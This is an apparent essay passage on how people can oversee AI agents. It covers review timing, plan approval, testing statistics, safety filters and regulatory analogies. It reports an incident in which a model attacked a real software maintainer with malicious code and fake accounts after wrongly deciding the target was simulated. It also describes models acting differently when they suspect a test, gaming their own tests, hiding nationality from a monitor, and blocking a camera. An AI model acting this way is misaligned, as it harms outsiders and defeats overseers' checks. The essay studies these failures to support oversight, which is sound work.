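*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) studies when a person should review an agent's work if they have time for only a few reviews. It models a task with a fixed number of stages, such as the sections of a document. In this model, the agent's work drifts further from what the person wants with each stage that passes without a review. A review removes part of the error so far, but later reviews take longer because there is more to read.

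If reading took no time, evenly spaced reviews would be best. Later reviews take longer, so it is better to schedule more reviews near the start, with gaps that stay the same or widen as the work goes on. The next table applies their method to a task with ten stages and three reviews, each of which halves the error in the work done since the previous review. The first column gives the burden of reading one finished stage, relative to the error each unreviewed stage adds.

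| Cost of reading one stage | Best stages for the three reviews |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 6 and 9 |
| 0.6 | 1, 4 and 8 |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 6 |
| 7 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Luo and Ding tested several review schedules on two tasks, with AI models playing the agent, the human reviewer and the judge. In the first task, the agent wrote 40 summaries of related research. With reviews at stages 1, 4 and 9, the summaries averaged 5.06 out of 10. With reviews at stages 7, 8 and 9, they averaged 5.05, but the reviewer had to read 60% more. Without any review, they averaged 3.93. In the second task, the agent built ten web pages. The pages scored 7.74 with reviews at stages 1, 3 and 6 and 7.56 with evenly spaced reviews, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With late reviews, they scored 6.58.

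Early review therefore saved reading time in both tasks and improved the result in one. This supports reviewing the plan, which is the earliest and shortest thing to read. The argument depends on the reviewer having to reread everything each time. Some of the developers interviewed felt they had to, because an agent asked to fix one thing might have changed others. With a reliable list of changes, later reviews would take less time and the best schedule would space reviews more evenly.

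In the model, all stages are also alike, and every error can still be corrected at the next review. In the charity's task, emails can't be recalled once sent, so one review belongs just before they go out, even though it comes late and there is a lot to read.

### How agents weaken their reviewers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that better timing won't be enough, because supervising agents makes people worse at it. Users have to check the agent while pursuing their own goals. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool results faster than anyone can read them, so users start to skim. They also get less practice at the work itself and become less able to recognize mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take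 over when it fails.

Training could make this worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, an agent may learn to write confident plans that tired reviewers find easy to approve.

Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Anthropic's test shows that attention falls within a single session. Evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from early studies of AI use. The training loop is a plausible prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test it. They also cite the developer interviews several times, and Passi worked on both papers, so the two aren't independent.

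They suggest six groups of remedies. Developers could make people think before approving, for instance by having them write down their own answer before they see the agent's. They could also limit the agent to asking about decisions that need human judgment, and present related changes together. Employers could provide breaks and rotate staff, and give people regular practice at doing the work without AI. Employers could also make sure that reviewers know the subject and don't benefit from approving quickly, and monitor them, for example by planting known errors to see who catches them.

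Anthropic's dangerous command was in effect a planted error, and it revealed a weakness that the approval rate alone could not. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge staff. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI. Nobody has yet tested the whole set of remedies with agents.

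The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. This difference is real, but people may still adapt by reviewing fewer actions more carefully, and several of the paper's proposed remedies would help them do so.

### The case for and against reviewing plans

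Before the agent does any work, its plan shows how it has understood the request. If the charity's agent had meant to send receipts only to people who gave more than $100, the treasurer could have seen this in the plan and corrected it in one sentence. Finding the mistake afterward would have meant checking 2,000 emails.

A plan also helps settle who was responsible. The treasurer approved emailing the receipts, so the agent didn't exceed its instructions by sending them. But the approved plan shows that the treasurer never agreed to leave out gifts. Without a plan, the treasurer and the agent's supplier could each blame the other.

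The main objection is that the reviewer approves a forecast. The agent wrote step 3 expecting the totals to match, and the plan didn't cover what it would do if they didn't. The nineteen planned zeros in the example system had the same problem, but the reviewer could check those actions against a rule, whereas the treasurer has only a request and five lines of text.

Approval may even do harm if it makes the reviewer less careful later, as it seemed to do for the developers who checked the plan instead of the code. But making the agent follow the plan exactly would be worse, because the agent would have merged the couples who share an address and tried to send all 2,000 emails at once.

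I would therefore keep plan review for the mistakes that are already visible when the agent writes the plan, mainly misunderstandings of the request.

 It gives little protection against mistakes that arise later, so an approved plan is no reason to skip the check before an irreversible step.

### Drexler's separation of roles

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), K. Eric Drexler proposes dividing planning and action among several AI systems. Some systems propose alternative plans, and others criticize and compare them. People use these assessments to choose a plan, and further systems carry it out as a set of limited tasks. Drexler compares this to a large organization and contrasts it with a single opaque agent that does everything. A system that writes a bad or deceptive plan has less power than such an agent, because it neither approves the plan nor carries it out.

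For the charity, one model could draft several plans for preparing the receipts, and a second could check the plans for mistakes. The treasurer could then choose one for a third model to carry out. The second model might well have flagged the possibility that the totals wouldn't match, and the treasurer could have decided in advance what to do about it.

If nobody asked, the third model would run into the mismatch at step 3. If it chose a response by itself, it would be proposing, judging and executing a new plan, and those roles would no longer be separate. It could instead send every change back for approval, but then the treasurer would have to approve even a change made to stay within the limit of 500 emails an hour.

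Drexler expects organizations to work in increments and adjust to results, so his proposal allows the first plan to change. But it assumes that the executing system can recognize which changes need a new decision, and that the judges can respond before the delay does much harm.

The judges also need to know what the executing system found. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when separate models plan, execute and evaluate, their exchanges can obscure critical information before any person sees it. Zhu and Cai add that multi-agent systems can have correlated failures. If the judge reads only the executing model's summary, it will learn only that the totals reportedly match. To check that, it would have to compare the original donor list with the bank statement. The judge should preferably be a different model from the executor, with different blind spots.

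The treasurer could make the division workable by deciding in advance which changes the agent must send back, such as any that alter the amount on a receipt. The agent could then spread out the emails without asking, but it would have to ask about the missing gifts and the couples who share an address. The treasurer could answer the question about the couples in a few seconds.

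## What approving an AI agent's policy would require

A treasurer who tells the agent to ask before changing the amount on any receipt has approved a small part of its policy. The rule applies whatever the agent finds, even after it drops its first plan. In principle, a reviewer could approve the whole policy this way, as the whaling commission accepted its procedure before seeing any catch limits.

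The commission had to judge a short formula whose only inputs were past catches and survey estimates. An AI agent's policy is a large neural network together with its harness, and it responds to any input from a person, file or website. That makes the policy much harder to judge, though there are ways to make the task smaller.

### Reading the policy or asking the agent

The duck program's table has 546 cells. Anyone can look up what it prescribes, and a reader can check in an hour whether more ducks ever lead to a shorter season.

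A neural network doesn't come with such a table. A reviewer can run it in one situation and see what it does, but this fills in only one cell. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a task already combine into more than a million situations, and an agent's record may be hundreds of pages long. Many models also choose partly at random, so one run may not be enough to fill in even one cell.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggests that an agent's answers about what it would do can be a poor guide to its behavior. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected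 real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the moment before the malicious submission in a simulation. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not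 to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in the experiment also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the models clearly contradicted their own behavior. An agent's answers to a reviewer's questions may therefore differ from how it behaves while trying to finish a task.

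### How many clean runs are enough

The remaining option is testing. If a policy fails in a share p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
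| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

To pass reliably, a policy has to fail much less often than the rate in the first column. A policy that fails once in 20,000 runs has half the failure rate that the last standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a failure. At one failure in 100,000 runs, the chance is 74%.

Long tasks raise the standard further. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a task of 500 decisions is 39%. To bring this below 1%, the rate per decision has to be about 1 in 50,000. Showing that the agent meets this rate takes about 150,000 decisions without a serious mistake, or 300 complete tasks.

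Testers can save effort by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose an agent can do serious damage only when it has permission to delete files, which happens in 1 task out of 1,000. If it passes 300 tests of that situation, this shows that it fails in less than 1% of such cases, and so in less than 1 in 100,000 tasks overall. Showing the same thing with random tasks would take 300,000 runs. This works only for situations that somebody has thought of, and a list of dangerous situations for a hacking exercise could easily have left out a stranger's software project.

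### When the agent suspects a test

The bound of 3/n also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose it recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and they rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. The testers usually don't know which 3,000 these are.

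Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the July behavior was. In each one, the model could attack someone who had nothing to do with the challenge.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
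| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 look far safer. However, Mythos 5 considered that the challenge might be a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often. The researchers couldn't tell whether the later models respect limits better or are just better at noticing when someone is checking.

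GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. In 89% of runs, its written reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it had concluded that nobody could be hurt. GPT-5.5's attack rate was zero, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier.

Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence than passing one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even if the model said it was in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 said the maintainer was part of a simulation, but the maintainer was real.

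Testers can try to make their tests harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup whose transcripts the models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment transcripts. This helps, but UK AISI still can't rule out that detecting the evaluation changes how models behave in its sabotage tests.

### Measurements the agent cannot change

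A policy turns measurements into actions, so an agent that controls the measurements can follow the policy exactly and still do damage. Suppose a charity's treasurer tells an AI agent to stop and ask whenever the donor list and the bank statement differ. The agent could delete undated gifts from the list until the totals match, then continue without asking, and it would not have broken the rule. The rule works only if the comparison uses the original list, stored where the agent can read it but not edit it.

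*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulation of this problem, built at Google DeepMind. An agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera with one of the two boxes and then score with both. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to score with both takes 25, the scores are 0.90 and 1.75. Only agents with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera.

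In the July incident, the agent influenced a measurement without touching any equipment. A rule against attacking outsiders requires someone to decide who is an outsider, and Mythos 5 decided this itself. It often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A list of permitted network addresses, enforced by software outside the model, would not have depended on the agent's judgment.

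### Every update is a new policy

Even a thorough approval covers only the version that the reviewer tested. In the simulated challenges, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra tried in 32%. An approval based on GPT-5.5's record would have been badly wrong about GPT-6 Astra. Changes to the harness, the tools or the kind of work can matter as much as a new model.

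If a developer releases a new version every month and each needs 30,000 runs, testing takes 360,000 runs a year. Some changes need fewer new runs, and Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, sort changes by how much of the testing has to be repeated. If only the required success rate or the price of human review changes, the reviewer can recalculate from the old records. If the definition of success changes, the reviewer can rescore the saved runs, as long as the records contain everything the new definition needs. If the agent, its tools or the cases themselves change materially, testing has to start over.

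### Keeping a way back

One way to make approval easier is to put a simple mechanism between the agent and the world, and approve that mechanism instead of the agent's policy. Control engineers do this with safety filters, which allow an action only if a verified fallback could still keep the system safe afterward.

In the example system with disturbances of up to 0.2 and u between −1 and 1, the fallback u = −0.25x keeps x between −4 and 4 forever. The filter therefore allows an action u only if 1.2x + u stays between −3.8 and 3.8, which leaves room for the worst disturbance. At x = 2, every action passes. At x = 3.4, the filter blocks any action above −0.28 and uses the fallback. The agent behind the filter can be a neural network that nobody understands, or the planner that pushed x into the trap, and x still stays between −4 and 4. The reviewer has to check one inequality and one fallback,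 using the same argument that proves recursive feasibility.

The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system of this kind since 2014. The computer keeps calculating a recovery maneuver, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up. It takes control only when waiting longer would make a crash unavoidable, so the pilot can otherwise fly as low as the mission requires.

The filter needs a correct model, a bound on the disturbances and a measurement of the state. It also needs a fallback, which many of an AI agent's actions don't have. For example, the agent's user can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't recall a sent email.

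People can sometimes supply the missing fallback by changing the tools. If the charity's mail program holds every message for a day before sending it, the treasurer has a day to cancel it. The delay makes the agent slower, and it helps only if somebody or something notices the mistake within the day. But with the delay in place, a filter can allow messages that would otherwise need approval.

### Training on short horizons

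Farquhar and colleagues propose changing how the agent learns, so that it doesn't acquire plans that no reviewer understands. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior led to the highest total reward over the task. That includes early actions that look pointless or harmless but set up a reward later, such as moving a box in front of a camera.

Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

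immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Later rewards do not count toward earlier actions. This is like receding-horizon control with a horizon of one step, in which a person's judgment takes the place of the terminal cost F. Pushing a box in front of the camera loses 0.01 and earns approval only if the overseer sees a good reason for it.

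Two of the three experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. Under MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

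In the second, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, presenting the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. Under MONA, the model did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality in an application made no difference to its decisions.

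The camera simulation was the third experiment, and there too MONA prevented the tampering.

The method failed when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the outcome, and the hidden signals came back. The overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether a step looks sensible and ignore how it turns out. In adaptive management, by contrast, managers of ducks or fish use results to correct their judgment. They can rely on those results because the animals don't manipulate the counts to their own advantage.

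MONA also has drawbacks. An agent trained this way won't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer can't follow, such as the move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 that top Go players first took for a blunder. The method also doesn't stop cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The agent still has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer, and the studies of human reviewers suggest that this is often easy. Farquhar and colleagues thought in January 2025 that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA. Tests on small two-step tasks don't show how much it would reduce the performance of an agent that works for days.

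### Deciding what a person has to see

A reviewer can also approve a rule for sending work to people and leave the agent's own policy unread. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested such rules on a medical task. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, for example whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It also states how confident it is. The rule accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The share of correct results is then

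R = c · a + (1 − c) · h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is how often those are right, and h is how often the clinicians are right.

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases, froze it, and tested the frozen rule on 375 others. A rule qualified if the data showed with 95% confidence that at least 76% of results would be correct. Of the 16 agents, two with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

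| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Correct among accepted answers | 78% | 84% |
| Correct overall, with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest clinician accuracy at which the rule qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 needs less review because its stated confidence better predicts when it is wrong. GLM-5.2 would have needed review of only 10.9% of its answers, and 76.2% of its results were correct. But the lower confidence bound on that accuracy was 72.5%, so its rule did not qualify.

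A threshold that just reaches the target on the first set of cases usually isn't enough. Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points higher, and across all the targets they tried, 95% of the frozen rules qualified. Without this margin, only 46% did.

No clinicians took part. The researchers assumed that h is 90%, and no rule in the study can do better than that. Reviewers who are tired or trusting may do much worse, as Anthropic's professional testers did when they refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The target of 76% is also low. Even with no errors, 375 cases could rule out only an error rate above 0.8%. The threshold also relies on a measurement that the agent supplies, so a developer who trained the agent to avoid review might teach it to sound more confident.

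This test required comparatively few runs because review came after the agent had finished, so the researchers could try every threshold on the same saved answers. If a person can step in midway, each candidate rule changes what happens next and needs its own runs.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study rules for intervening partway through an agent's task. They leave the original agent unchanged and add a small layer that chooses at each step whether to act or ask. The person simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

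| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, acting without asking can't leave the person worse off if it benefits the agent. The first is that a single shared quantity reflects what each side gains by changing its own behavior. The second is that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, but that makes the result almost true by definition.

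The experiments give more evidence on whether such a layer can learn when to ask. In a grid with lava that the original agent had never encountered, the shared reward subtracted 50 for stepping into lava, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent asked on about 28% of steps. In simulated office and household tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. At those rates, in a task with 490 safe steps and 10 risky ones, the agent would ask about 29 times and have a 6% chance of missing at least one risky step.

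The penalties give the reviewer something definite to approve. In the grid, the penalty is 0.2 for asking and 50 for a violation. If the person always prevents the violation, asking is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. If the person prevented only 13.6% of violations, the threshold would rise to about 3%, so poor reviewers are also a reason for an agent to ask less often.

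In the office tasks, another language model played the person, and the designers had marked the risky points in advance, which real work doesn't offer. The person also can't override an agent that chooses to act. Overman and Bayati deliberately left out an override to study when an agent will defer by choice, so the layer gives no protection when the agent wrongly decides it needn't ask.

### Proof instead of samples

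In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose methods that would replace much of the testing with proof. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model, or does so with at least a stated probability.

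The fallback in the safety filter shows what a proof can do. With u = −0.25x, the next x is 0.95x + w. If x is between −4 and 4 and w is at most 0.2 in size, the next x can be at most 0.95 × 4 + 0.2 = 4 in size, so x stays in that range forever. This holds for every starting state in the range and every sequence of disturbances within the bound, which no number of test runs could establish. The proof also doesn't rely on test runs that the agent could recognize as tests.

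The most serious objection is that the certificate applies only to the world model. If the true growth factor is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the algebra is still correct, but x can leave the range. Engineers can measure a chemical reactor's growth factor and put limits on the error. For an agent that writes to donors, the world model would have to predict what people do after reading an email. A model good enough for that might be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

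Specifications pose a similar problem. One can define a correct receipt exactly, but nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything an agent might do online. A proof also can't cover situations that were left out of it, such as a thief getting the treasurer's password.

Supporters can reply that a world model may be cautious instead of exact. A model that allows for growth factors up to 1.3 and disturbances up to 0.2 still gives a valid proof, though the highest safe x falls from 4 to 2.67. They can also point out that the system can compare each measurement with the model's predictions and switch to a fallback when the two disagree. Both replies are convincing for machines with a few measurable variables and for software whose purpose someone can state precisely. They help much less when the main uncertainty is how people will react.

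### Regulators who approve changes in advance

Regulators have some experience approving rules for later changes. Makers of AI medical software often want to retrain it after it goes on sale, and each significant change used to require a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a 2022 change in the law, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the product. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA says the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new submission.

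For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining every year on scans from new hospitals. Each new version would have to show, with 95% confidence, that it finds at least 90% of strokes. In a test on 1,000 new scans of stroke patients, it would have to find roughly 916. If it found fewer, the old version would stay in use. A version that also looks for tumors would be outside the plan and need a separate review.

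A plan for the charity's agent could similarly allow a new model that passes the same tests on fresh cases, but not a new tool for making payments. This would deal with drift without a full review of every update. However, agents are harder to test than stroke software, which does one narrow job, and doctors usually find out whether the patient had a stroke. Success is harder to define for an agent that does whatever people ask.

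Researchers running an adaptive clinical trial test the results repeatedly as they come in and may stop early, drop a treatment or change the number of patients, but only under rules written beforehand. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments added and dropped drugs while it ran. It started in March 2020 and by June had shown that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives.

The rules matter because every look at the data is another chance to be misled. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If researchers test five times at equal intervals and stop at the first success, that chance rises to about 14%. Statisticians correct for this by using a stricter threshold at each look. Testing at about 1.6% each time keeps the total at 5%. Another method is to require very strong evidence at the early looks and save most of the 5% for the last.

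An AI developer who tests version after version until one passes has the same problem. Suppose five versions each fail on average once in 10,000 runs, and each gets a fresh test of 30,000 runs. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 23%. To allow five attempts and keep the overall chance of a lucky pass near 5%, a reviewer should hold each attempt to 1%, which takes about 46,000 clean runs instead of 30,000.

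In many clinical trials, an independent committee sees the early results while the sponsor and the doctors do not, so that the results can't influence how they run the trial. Reviewers of AI agents have an additional reason to keep test cases from the developer. The cases may end up in the training data, and the next version may pass because it was trained on them.
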